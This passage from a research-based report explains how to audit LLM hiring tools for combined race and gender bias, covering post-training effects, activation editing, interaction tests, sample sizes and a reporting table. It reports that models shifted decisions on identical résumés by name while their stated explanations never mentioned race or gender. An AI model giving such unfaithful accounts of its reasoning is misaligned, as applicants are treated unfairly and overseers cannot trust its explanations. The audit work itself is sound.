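A name can also fail to suggest the intended race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* tested this by asking four models to guess the gender and race of 504 of its invented applicants, first from the full profile and then from the title and name alone. The models were allowed to answer that they couldn't tell. The table shows how often they named the intended group.

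| Intended group | Full profile | Title and name only |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| White | 7.7% | 30.4% |

Extra details made the White applicants' race harder to identify. The alumni network and volunteering on their profiles could belong to someone of any race, and the models returned "cannot tell" 87% of the time. A gap between Black and White applicants in this study is therefore a gap between people whose race is clear from the profile and people whose race is not.

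The models identified fewer than half the Black applicants from names alone, so an experiment that uses only names may understate how a model treats someone it recognizes as Black. If a model scores applicants two points lower when it recognizes them as Black, but recognizes only half of the Black applicants, the measured gap is one point. The models identified gender from the title and name in 99.9% of answers, which may be one reason gender gaps in pay estimates are more consistent than race gaps. If a model recognized Black men's names more often than Black women's, that difference could also create a false interaction between race and gender, but the published figures combine men and women.

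The check is also imperfect, because a model may answer "cannot tell" out of caution about guessing a person's race and still respond to the name when it sets a salary.

### Why the direction changes between studies

Differences in names can't explain every conflict between studies, because results sometimes reverse when the names stay the same. Nghiem and colleagues used one list of names for hiring and pay, and the two models they tested chose White women most often but offered them lower pay than White men. The difference in task is therefore the best explanation for why women often do well in hiring tests and badly in pay tests.

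Results also depend on the model. Gao and colleagues kept the task fixed and found that GPT-3.5 favored White applicants, while later models favored Black applicants or neither group. They describe this as a change between generations, but their results for Meta's models complicate that account. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black applicants by 3.0 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no significant race gap. The difference between these two Llama models is about as large as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini.

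Occupation can reverse a result within a single study. Nghiem and colleagues had the models choose among four women of different races, so an even split would be 25% each. Llama 3 picked the Black woman for 6% of accounting jobs and 36.5% of DJ jobs. It picked the Hispanic woman for 8.5% of accounting jobs and 40.5% of housekeeping jobs. Some choices matched no obvious stereotype. For example, GPT-3.5 picked the Asian woman for 61.5% of drywall installer jobs.

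The wording of the job advertisement also affects recommendations. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for non-White candidates. The racial result is easier to interpret because the job titles stayed the same. In the gender test, the titles changed along with the wording, for example from Senior Sales Strategist to Patient Care Coordinator, so the models may have been responding to the occupation. The prompts also stated each candidate's gender or race outright, and the effects could be weaker if names were the only signal.

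### Did post-training reverse the bias?

One popular explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to favor White and male names, and that post-training then overcorrects. Gao and colleagues point out that models that favored Black applicants more strongly also tended to favor women more strongly, as one would expect if both biases had a single cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models and detected 22 gender biases, all favoring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favoring minorities. These patterns fit the explanation but don't show that post-training caused them.

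A better test compares a base model, which has learned only from raw text, with the post-trained version of the same model. Wang and colleagues compared ten such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. They fitted a logistic regression to the models' choices between two candidates, giving each characteristic a weight. The table shows some of these weights. In the first two rows, positive weights mean that the model favored women and Black candidates.

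| Characteristic | Base models | Post-trained models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the advantages for women and Black candidates. It does amplify their advantages in selection, but the weights on qualifications grew nearly as much. The base models chose almost at random, and when a model's choices become less random, all its weights grow, as they do when τ is lowered in the formula for forced choices. Being a woman had the same effect as about 3.3 months of work experience in the base models and 3.8 months after post-training. The base models' weights are too imprecise to distinguish a fivefold increase from a fourfold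 one, so post-training may have mostly exposed a preference that these models already had.

On average, these base models leaned slightly toward women and Black candidates rather than White men. Bone and colleagues, who used names and tested ten pairs of mostly different models, found that seven base models significantly favored women and none favored men. Five base models favored Black names and three favored White ones.

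After post-training, none of the ten models significantly favored White names, which gives the hypothesis some support. The average shift toward Black names was about 1.5 points, but it was close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The average shift toward women was 1.1 points, or 0.5 without the model that changed most. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race instead of using a name, which may be why they found a more consistent effect.

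Other kinds of tests also give mixed results. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had models write about workers without specifying their gender in the prompt. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times those of the base model after the first stage of post-training and 3.1 times after the last. The models still followed stereotypes about which jobs women do. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training raised the level of expertise in models' answers but did not change the ranking of demographic groups much.

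GPT-3.5, the main example of a model that favored White men, is a further problem for the hypothesis because OpenAI had post-trained it too. If post-training explains why later models differ from GPT-3.5, the methods must have changed between 2023 and 2024, and comparing base models with finished ones can't test whether they did. Recent base models may also have learned from web pages that contain chatbots' answers, so their behavior may not reflect human writing alone.

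A direct test would post-train several copies of one base model, changing only the examples about fairness and discrimination. If the advantage for women and Black candidates comes from those examples, it should shrink in the copies trained without them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also suggests testing whether women keep their advantage in stereotypically male jobs, since its hiring test covered only software engineering.

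Wang and colleagues' analysis shows how race and gender combine, which their headline averages do not. Among candidates who reported no disability, the post-trained models gave White women 14% better odds of selection than equally qualified White men. The odds were 10% better for Black men and 23% better for Black women. Together, the separate race and gender effects predict 25% for Black women, and chance could explain the difference. So post-training increased the race and gender advantages in these models without producing a detectable interaction between them.

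### Why anti-bias instructions failed

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder of the law, and another told models neither to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups nor to favor them. With simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work, and the race and gender gaps were close to zero.

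The gaps appeared when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta. Asking for a short explanation before the decision removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

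Meta's description mentioned diversity, which could have encouraged the models to favor minorities. But the gaps were similar after the researchers deleted those passages.

Lower acceptance rates probably caused some of the increase. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompts and 40% with the realistic ones, and a model that accepts almost everyone can't accept one group much more often than another. But lower acceptance rates can't explain the whole increase. By a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell curve, they would have widened Mistral's racial gap from 2 points to about 4, but the actual gap was 11.

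The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signs of race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience, and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for lacking modern technology experience.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

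Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activity. At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. One can think of an activation as a point in space, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented prompts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group at every layer. Do the same for men and women.
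2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u* for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups along each direction.
4. While the model reads a real application, move every activation *v* to both midpoints:

new *v* = *v* − (*v*·*u*<sub>race</sub> − *b*<sub>race</sub>)*u*<sub>race</sub> − (*v*·*u*<sub>gender</sub> − *b*<sub>gender</sub>)*u*<sub>gender</sub>

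Here *v*·*u* is how far the activation lies along the direction. After the change, the model's activations for an application from a woman and one from a man are the same along the gender direction.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Morehouse is a men's college, so it also suggests gender. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

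But the edit also increased Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate with realistic prompts from 53.5% to 67%. Raising one group's acceptance rate to match the other's would increase the average by half the gap, or about 6 points at most, so the edit must have changed the model's decisions in some other way too. An employer can use the method only with a model whose internal activity it can access, which rules out GPT and Claude.

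Karvonen and Marks tested race and gender separately, so they don't show whether the edit removes an interaction, and it may not always do so. A model's activations could contain a third direction that pushes Black women and White men one way, and White women and Black men the other. That direction would cancel out of the average for each race and each gender, so the second step couldn't find it. The table gives an invented example in which the edit removes both main effects and leaves the interaction.

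| Interview rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 30% | 38% | 36% | 52% |
| After the edit | 41% | 37% | 37% | 41% |

After the edit, men, women, Black applicants and White applicants all average 39%, so separate tests of race and gender would find no remaining gaps. But the interaction contrast is still 8 points, and Black men now do worse than White men.

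The edit would remove the interaction if the model combined separate signals of race and gender, because it erases both from the first layer on. But a first name such as Lakisha signals both at once, and a model may have learned to respond to the name directly. Karvonen and Marks suggest extending the method to several directions for combined groups. Four groups need three directions, and eight need seven.

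### Removing names

Deleting the name from an application is simpler and works with any model. It removes every effect of the name, including any interaction between race and gender, and doesn't require knowing how the model represents either. It is therefore a reasonable first step for an employer whose model responds to names.

Removing the name leaves everything else on the résumé. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and gender after removing obvious clues, and Tan and colleagues found gaps on nameless résumés that mentioned languages and hobbies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, warmer or more assertive wording changed pay estimates even when the name stayed the same.

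AI writing tools may add new clues to a candidate's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and had them write a résumé for each profile under 40 names. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles, such as *Beraterin* for a female consultant, with neutral forms. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared could still reliably tell the résumés written for women from those written for men. Because the profiles were identical, the differences came from the models. The program was much less successful at telling résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish names.

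So a woman who uses a model to write her résumé could reveal her gender even to an employer that hides names. The experiment shows only that a screening model would have the information to treat her differently, not that it would.

Removing names can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If a model favors Black women, as many recent ones seem to in hiring decisions, they would lose that advantage and might still face a penalty for their wording or work history. An employer can check for this by running the same applications with and without names and comparing the results for each combination of race and gender, which requires a separate record of applicants' race and gender.

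## What an intersectional audit should measure

An employer that tests its hiring model under different names still has to decide which results to compare, how many applications to run and what counts as a problem. The best starting point is a correspondence experiment that submits each application under every combination of race and gender. An employer with hiring records should analyze them too, because they show what happened to real applicants.

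### Selection, scores and pay

An audit should report selection rates, scores and pay separately for every combination of race and gender, because results on one measure are a poor guide to results on the others. Rozado found that models chose women clearly more often than men but rated them almost equally. In the 2024 tests by Nghiem and colleagues, models favored White women most in hiring but offered them lower pay than White men in most occupations.

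The audit should report rates and amounts as well as gaps, because the same ratio can mean many lost callbacks or only a few. Rates also help readers recognize when a small gap means very little. Boufaied and colleagues asked six models multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. When a question didn't contain enough information, the models mostly answered that they couldn't tell, which left few answers in which bias could appear. Similarly, a hiring model that rejects nearly everyone leaves little room for a gap in percentage points.

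An audit should compare each group with both a fixed reference group, such as White men, and the average of all groups. A fixed reference makes different models easier to compare, but anything unusual about that group changes every gap. Suppose a model takes 2 points off White men's scores and treats the other seven groups alike. Those seven groups then each have a 2-point advantage over White men. Relative to the average of all eight, White men are 1.75 points below and every other group is 0.25 above, which describes what the model did much better. The average should count each group equally, or it will mostly reflect the largest one. Scoring the same résumés without names, as Webster did, adds a third comparison.

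### A test that finds interactions where there are none

Group averages show which group is worst off, but only a comparison with the additive prediction can show an interaction. Many audits instead test whether a combined group fares worse than either attribute alone would suggest. This test is looser because a group can meet it when its penalties simply add up. Rahul and colleagues call it the single-attribute criterion. To measure its false alarm rate, they built 150 synthetic datasets from real models' answers, keeping the effect of each attribute but removing every interaction. Any subgroup that a test flagged was therefore a false alarm. Of the 738 subgroups in each dataset, the single-attribute criterion flagged 66.1 on average, and their own test flagged 0.09.

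They also planted interactions of known size in the data and counted how many each method found.

| What the method measures | What it compares the data with | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a subgroup is farther from the average than either attribute alone | Data with everyone's identity shuffled | 66.1 | 47.9% |
| The same | Data that keep each attribute's effect | 0.03 | 32.4% |
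| Distance from the additive prediction | Data that keep each attribute's effect | 0.09 | 84.4% |

Most of the false flags come from shuffling identities. Audits often check significance by assigning people's identities at random, which shows what the results would look like if identity made no difference. A dataset with a gender effect and a religion effect easily looks significant by comparison, even if the two effects only add. When Rahul and colleagues kept the separate effects in the comparison data, the single-attribute criterion raised even fewer false flags than their own test. The contrast between 66.1 and 0.09 therefore overstates the fault in the criterion itself.

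The repaired criterion still missed two thirds of the planted interactions. Rahul and colleagues described each subgroup by its average on nine traits, such as anxiety and extraversion, and an interaction can change those averages without moving the subgroup much farther from the overall average. For moderately sized interactions of this kind, their test found 53% and the repaired criterion found none.

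With a single outcome such as salary, an interaction between race and gender can only raise or lower the result, so the interaction contrast measures it directly. An auditor comparing two genders and four races doesn't need anything more elaborate. The method is more useful when there are many attributes or outcomes to search.

### Testing against an additive prediction

The method of Rahul and colleagues has five steps:

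1. They generated 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to fit caste. If most of the Dalit women had also been poor, an effect of class could have passed for an interaction between caste and gender.
2. A model rated each person on up to 82 statements about personality and mental health, one at a time. A regression then estimated a separate effect for every value of every attribute, with no interactions. Adding the effects of a person's six values gives the additive prediction.
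3. For every pair of values that at least 50 people shared, they averaged the differences between the model's actual ratings and the predictions. The size of this average is the subgroup's distance from the additive prediction.
4. To see how large that distance could get by chance, they kept each person's prediction, flipped the sign of the leftover difference at random and added the two back together. In a subgroup with a real interaction, the leftovers lean the same way, and random flipping makes them cancel. The separate effects of the attributes survive. They did this 2,000 times.
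5. They put all 738 distances on a common scale, since small subgroups vary more by chance, and recorded the largest one in each of the 2,000 artificial datasets. A subgroup counted as significant only if it beat 95% of those maximums.

Across 13 open models, this test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups, or 3.0%. The single-attribute criterion, with shuffled identities, flagged 52, and only about nine subgroups appeared on both lists. An auditor who used the single-attribute criterion would therefore have reported more than twice as many interactions, most of them incorrectly.

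The most consistent interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. All 13 models described queer transgender people as more extraverted than the two labels separately predict, and generally as less anxious. Neither difference is obviously harmful. The anxiety effect was tiny, at 0.28 points on a 21-point scale in a typical model, and it weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Rahul and colleagues say that their measure detects interaction and that an audit has to judge harm separately. A group can also suffer a large penalty without any interaction, and their test would correctly not flag it.

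The 3.0% figure comes from models rating personality, so it does not estimate how often race and gender interact in hiring. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again in a fresh sample, which is a good reason to repeat an audit before acting on one surprising result.

Rounding creates another problem for hiring because models tend to answer in whole numbers or multiples of five. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 4.0 for a White man, and being a woman and being Black each lower it by 0.3.

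| | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying rating | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Rating after rounding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The underlying effects of race and gender only add, but rounding puts the whole penalty on the Black woman and makes the interaction contrast −1. Averaging over many résumés removes much but not all of this distortion. With rounded answers, Rahul and colleagues' test raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets that had no planted interactions, compared with a target of 5%. The published alternatives they tried did so in 73% to 100% of datasets. They recommend confirming any single result with an ordinal model, a statistical method that treats answers as ordered categories instead of exact quantities.

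### How many applications and how many names

Detecting an interaction contrast takes about four times as many applications as detecting a main effect of the same size. If an auditor sends *N* applications, split equally among four race-gender groups, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of each group's average is σ² ÷ (*N*/4), or 4σ²/*N*.

- The main effect of gender is half the sum of two gaps, so it gives each of the four averages a weight of ½. Its variance is 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/*N* = 4σ²/*N*, and its standard error is 2σ/√*N*.
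- The interaction contrast is one gap minus the other, so each average has a weight of 1. Its variance is 4 × 4σ²/*N* = 16σ²/*N*, and its standard error is 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error of an interaction contrast is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many applications. If σ is 10 points, an auditor needs about 3,100 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 1 point, and about 12,500 for an interaction contrast of 1 point. If the contrast is only half a point, which is quite plausible, the number rises to about 50,000. Using the same résumés for all four groups lowers σ and all of these numbers, but the factor of four remains.

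Some researchers already have enough data to compare the gender gap across races but don't report the comparison. Gao and colleagues ran their gender test on 24,024 job postings twice, once with Black names and once with White ones. If gender changed GPT-3.5's answers about as often as race did, the standard error of the difference between the two gender gaps would be about 0.2 percentage points, by a rough calculation. They could have published the gender gap for each race without collecting more data.

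More applications can't make up for too few names. Names within a group differ in how common they are, what class they suggest, and other ways. If the effects of those differences have a standard deviation of 1 point and the auditor uses ten names per group, they alone produce a standard error of 0.63 points in the interaction contrast, however many résumés carry each name. With 40 names per group, it falls to 0.32 points.

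The analysis also has to account for the fact that answers about the same résumé, or under the same name, tend to be similar. Treating 100 résumés under one name as 100 independent results makes the audit look more precise than it is. The mixed-effects model that Nghiem and colleagues used for biographies in 2024 can also give each name its own baseline. A simpler option is to recalculate the gaps many times, randomly sampling names and résumés rather than individual answers, and see how much the gaps vary.

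With four races, there are three interaction contrasts against White applicants, which makes 90 tests across 30 occupations. Four or five of these will look significant by chance. An auditor should choose a few main comparisons in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the rest. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% by the number of tests, but this is stricter than necessary here because the tests overlap, with every contrast reusing the same White applicants. An auditor can account for the overlap by comparing each result with the largest one that chance produces, as Rahul and colleagues do.

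### Results by occupation

An average over all jobs can hide gaps, just as an average over all women can. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in *PNAS* in November 2026, found almost no overall gender gap in scores. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the researchers had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, varying the applicant's gender. The models then rated the candidates and suggested pay.

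In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. In a simulation of the first round of screening, the 2.7% gap made women 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass. The higher score a model might give a woman applying to be a nurse doesn't help her when she applies to be an electrician.

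For pay, by contrast, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average when the prompt stated the candidate's gender, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The shortfall reached about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 tended to suggest more.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains only some of the conflict. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher whether a job had many women or few, and every model in Rozado's first experiment preferred women across a mix of 70 professions.

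Carrasco Farré also recommends auditing each occupation separately, which is right in principle but requires many résumés. The study varied only gender, and its 360 résumés per occupation would leave just 45 for each of eight combined groups. A plan that needs fewer résumés is to sort occupations into a few bands before looking at the results, for example by the share of women in each, and report every combined group within each band. An employer that hires for only three jobs should test just those three. Any overall average should weight occupations by number of applicants, because equal weighting can let an advantage in a rarely advertised job cancel a penalty in a common one.

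### Decisions that change with the name

A model can also treat every group equally on average and still make individual decisions that depend on the name. Suppose it accepts one résumé under a Black woman's name and rejects it under a White man's, then does the reverse with the next résumé. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, so a comparison of averages shows no difference, even though changing the name changed the decision on both résumés.

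In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in résumé summaries, which recruiters may read instead of the originals. They built 1,073 résumés from standard descriptions of American jobs, paired them with real advertisements and submitted each under names associated with eight race and gender groups. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth judging their fit for the job. The summaries didn't mention race or gender, and nearly all omitted the first name.

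On average, the groups' summaries differed in length by less than one word and in tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in a small share of cases, the fourth sentence changed noticeably. For example, when the name suggested an Asian woman, Llama described an applicant for a chief executive's job as able to direct staff and work with the board. It described the same applicant under a Black man's name as having experience in managing staff and in fiscal accountability. A program that rates how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first description 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

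To see whether such differences affect decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table uses summaries that Gemma wrote. A large difference means one applicant's scores varied by at least 2 points across the eight names. The flip rate is the share of pairs of names for which one version reached a cutoff of 6 and the other didn't. For example, if seven of the eight versions pass, seven of the 28 pairs have different outcomes, so the flip rate is 25%.

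| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini: large differences | GPT-4o-mini: flip rate | Gemma: large differences | Gemma: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models read the original résumés, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, that pattern disappeared or became negligible, but their decisions flipped more often. An audit that measured only group averages would show an improvement and miss the increase in flipped decisions.

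The whole summary is the more realistic case, and its flip rates are much closer to those for the original résumés. GPT-4o-mini's rate was lower than for the résumés. The fourth sentence still had some influence. Among the tenth of applicants for whom that sentence varied most, 15.2% had large differences when the models read the whole summary, about twice the rate for the résumés.

Much of this instability appears even when the name stays the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an extreme change in wording, rerunning the same name did too. The audit should therefore run every application at least twice under the same name and compare how often decisions flip on a rerun with how often they flip when the name changes. If the rates are 4% and 6%, the name accounts for roughly 2 percentage points. Flips on a rerun are also unfair to applicants, but an employer can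 reduce them by averaging several runs. Nghiem and colleagues also suggest using reruns to pick out unstable cases for a person to review, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race or gender.

Commercial products show the same kind of randomness. Privacy International's July 2026 investigation *Humanless Resources?* tested two recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts.

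In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from fairness benchmarks outside hiring that mentioned one attribute, such as an employee's gender, and added another, such as her age, without changing the right answer. Across ten models, overall scores on some tasks changed little because new errors and newly corrected answers partly offset each other, so they reported the two separately. A hiring audit can likewise report how many résumés a Black woman's name moves from rejection to acceptance and how many it moves from acceptance to rejection, instead of only the difference.

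### The rest of the hiring process

A model's recommendation is usually one stage of several, and small gaps can build up across them. If Black women advance at 92% of White men's rate at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule. Over all three, their rate is 0.92³, or about 78%, of White men's, which is below the rule's 80% threshold.

The *PNAS* study found gender gaps in both the writing and the scoring of résumés. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program could still identify the intended gender of 81% of the résumés, so the models had written about women and men differently. The models also scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed. Detailed information about education and experience narrowed the differences in writing but not the bias in scoring. An auditor who tested only the scoring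 of fixed résumés would miss the differences in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the experiments didn't follow real applicants, so they can't show how many jobs or how much money people lost because of the gaps.

A person normally handles the last stage, and employers often present this human review as a safeguard. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested that idea in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, people favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

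That is strong evidence against relying on human reviewers to correct a biased model, though the participants were not making real hires, and the recommendations varied by race rather than by race and gender together. An employer could run the same comparison by having its own recruiters judge the same applications with and without the model's advice, then reporting their final choices for each combination of race and gender. If recruiters override the model more often for White men than for Hispanic women, the final gap will be wider than the one in the model's output.

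### Other ways to summarize the gaps

The simplest summary is the worst-group gap, the difference between the groups with the best and worst results. An employer can use it to see how bad the problem is for the people it affects most, whether or not race and gender interact. The audit should name the two groups and give a margin of error that allows for chance, which tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of eight averages.

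James Foulds and colleagues proposed another measure, differential fairness, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2020). A system meets it at level ε (epsilon) if, for every pair of combined groups A and B and every possible outcome,

*e*<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ (probability of the outcome for A) ÷ (probability of the outcome for B) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup>.

An ε of 0 means identical treatment. In the earlier four-fifths example, selection rates ranged from 50% for White men to 38% for Black women, a ratio of 1.32, so ε is 0.27. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22 for acceptances.

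A system that meets the differential fairness standard for combined groups also meets it for race alone and gender alone. For example, the acceptance rate for all women is an average of the rates for White women and Black women, so it can't be higher or lower than both. Unlike the measure from Kearns and colleagues, differential fairness doesn't give small groups less weight.

But one small group can determine the result. If nobody in a group of ten gets an interview, the ratio is infinite, so Foulds and colleagues smooth the estimates, in effect adding a few imaginary applicants to each group. The measure can also exaggerate differences in rare outcomes. If two groups have acceptance rates of 99% and 98%, ε is 0.69 because the second group's rejection rate is double the first's. Like the worst-group gap, ε doesn't measure whether race and gender interact.

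The third option is multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), a method from epidemiology. Clare Evans and colleagues set out a version in 2018 to study health differences across many combinations of race, gender, income and education. The researcher first estimates how much of the variation in an outcome lies between combined groups instead of between people in the same group. The researcher then adds the separate effects of each attribute to the model to see how much of the variation between groups they explain. Any remaining variation between groups is evidence of interaction.

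MAIHDA pulls each group's estimate toward the additive prediction, most strongly for the smallest groups. Suppose interactions typically move a group by 2 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The method keeps a fraction 2² ÷ (2² + 10²/*n*) of a group's departure from the prediction, where *n* is the number of people in the group. For 25 people, that fraction is half, so a shortfall of 6 points becomes 3. For 400 people, it is 94%. This prevents many false alarms but can understate a real penalty on a small group.

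In Rahul and colleagues' benchmark, MAIHDA found 76% of the planted interactions in rounded data, about as many as their own test. But only 28% of its flags were correct, compared with 72% of their test's. They designed both the benchmark and the test they compared it with, and ran MAIHDA on just 30 datasets. They also used MAIHDA to flag individual subgroups, though its main strength is describing how much groups vary overall. A more basic problem is that an audit of two genders and four races has only eight group averages. After accounting for the overall average, one gender effect and three race effects, only three independent pieces of information about interactions remain, too few to estimate how much interactions vary. MAIHDA is better suited to audits that cover dozens of groups.

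None of the three measures can replace the table of results for each group. A regulator that needs one number should probably use the worst-group gap, because an employer or applicant can understand it without a statistician.

### The case against finer groups

Dividing applicants more finely leaves fewer people in each group, and some critics conclude that the results for small groups are too noisy to publish. This is a serious objection for hiring records. Merging groups makes the numbers look more reliable, but they no longer measure outcomes for the small group. It is better to publish that group's result with its size and margin of error, combine several years of data where possible, and draw no conclusion if the margin is too wide.

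The objection mostly fails in an experiment, because the auditor decides how many applications each group sends. In Rahul and colleagues' study, the main sample had too few people in many combinations of caste and class to reveal an interaction between them, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a lack of bias. They then took the same fictional people and changed only two labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, separately and together. In 12 of the 13 models, this produced a larger interaction than a control test that changed two labels to neighboring levels.

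The other objection is that the categories are arbitrary. American audits usually put all Asian applicants in one category, but in Tan and colleagues' experiment in Singapore, models ranked Chinese candidates near the top and Indian candidates at the bottom. An average for all Asian candidates would have hidden that gap. Splitting the category helps, but as Kong objects, one could keep splitting forever. Some combinations also make no sense. Rahul and colleagues' random assignment produced men described as lesbians, and a model's odd response to such a profile may result from the contradictory description rather than bias.

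Auditors cannot test every combination of traits, but testing race and gender only separately is as arbitrary a limit as any other. They can choose groups that the law protects, that have a documented history of exclusion in the occupation, or that did badly in an earlier test, and they should choose before seeing the results. Publishing the anonymous data from an experiment also lets other people analyze it using different groups.

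### A reporting table

An audit of eight race and gender groups could fit its main results into the following form.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Setting | Model version, date, prompt, occupations and any cutoff |
| Outcomes | Selection rate, average score and average pay for each combined group, with the number of applications |
| Position | Each group's gap from White men and from the equally weighted average of all groups, with margins of error |
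| Interaction | Gender gap within each race, and the contrast with the gap among White applicants, as a difference and as a ratio |
| Precision | Number of names and résumés per group, how the analysis handles repeated use of both, and the number of tests |
| Occupation | The same results for each occupation, or for bands chosen in advance |
| Instability | Share of decisions that change with the name, and share that change when the same name runs again |
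| Process | Results at each stage, and the final decisions of recruiters with and without the model |
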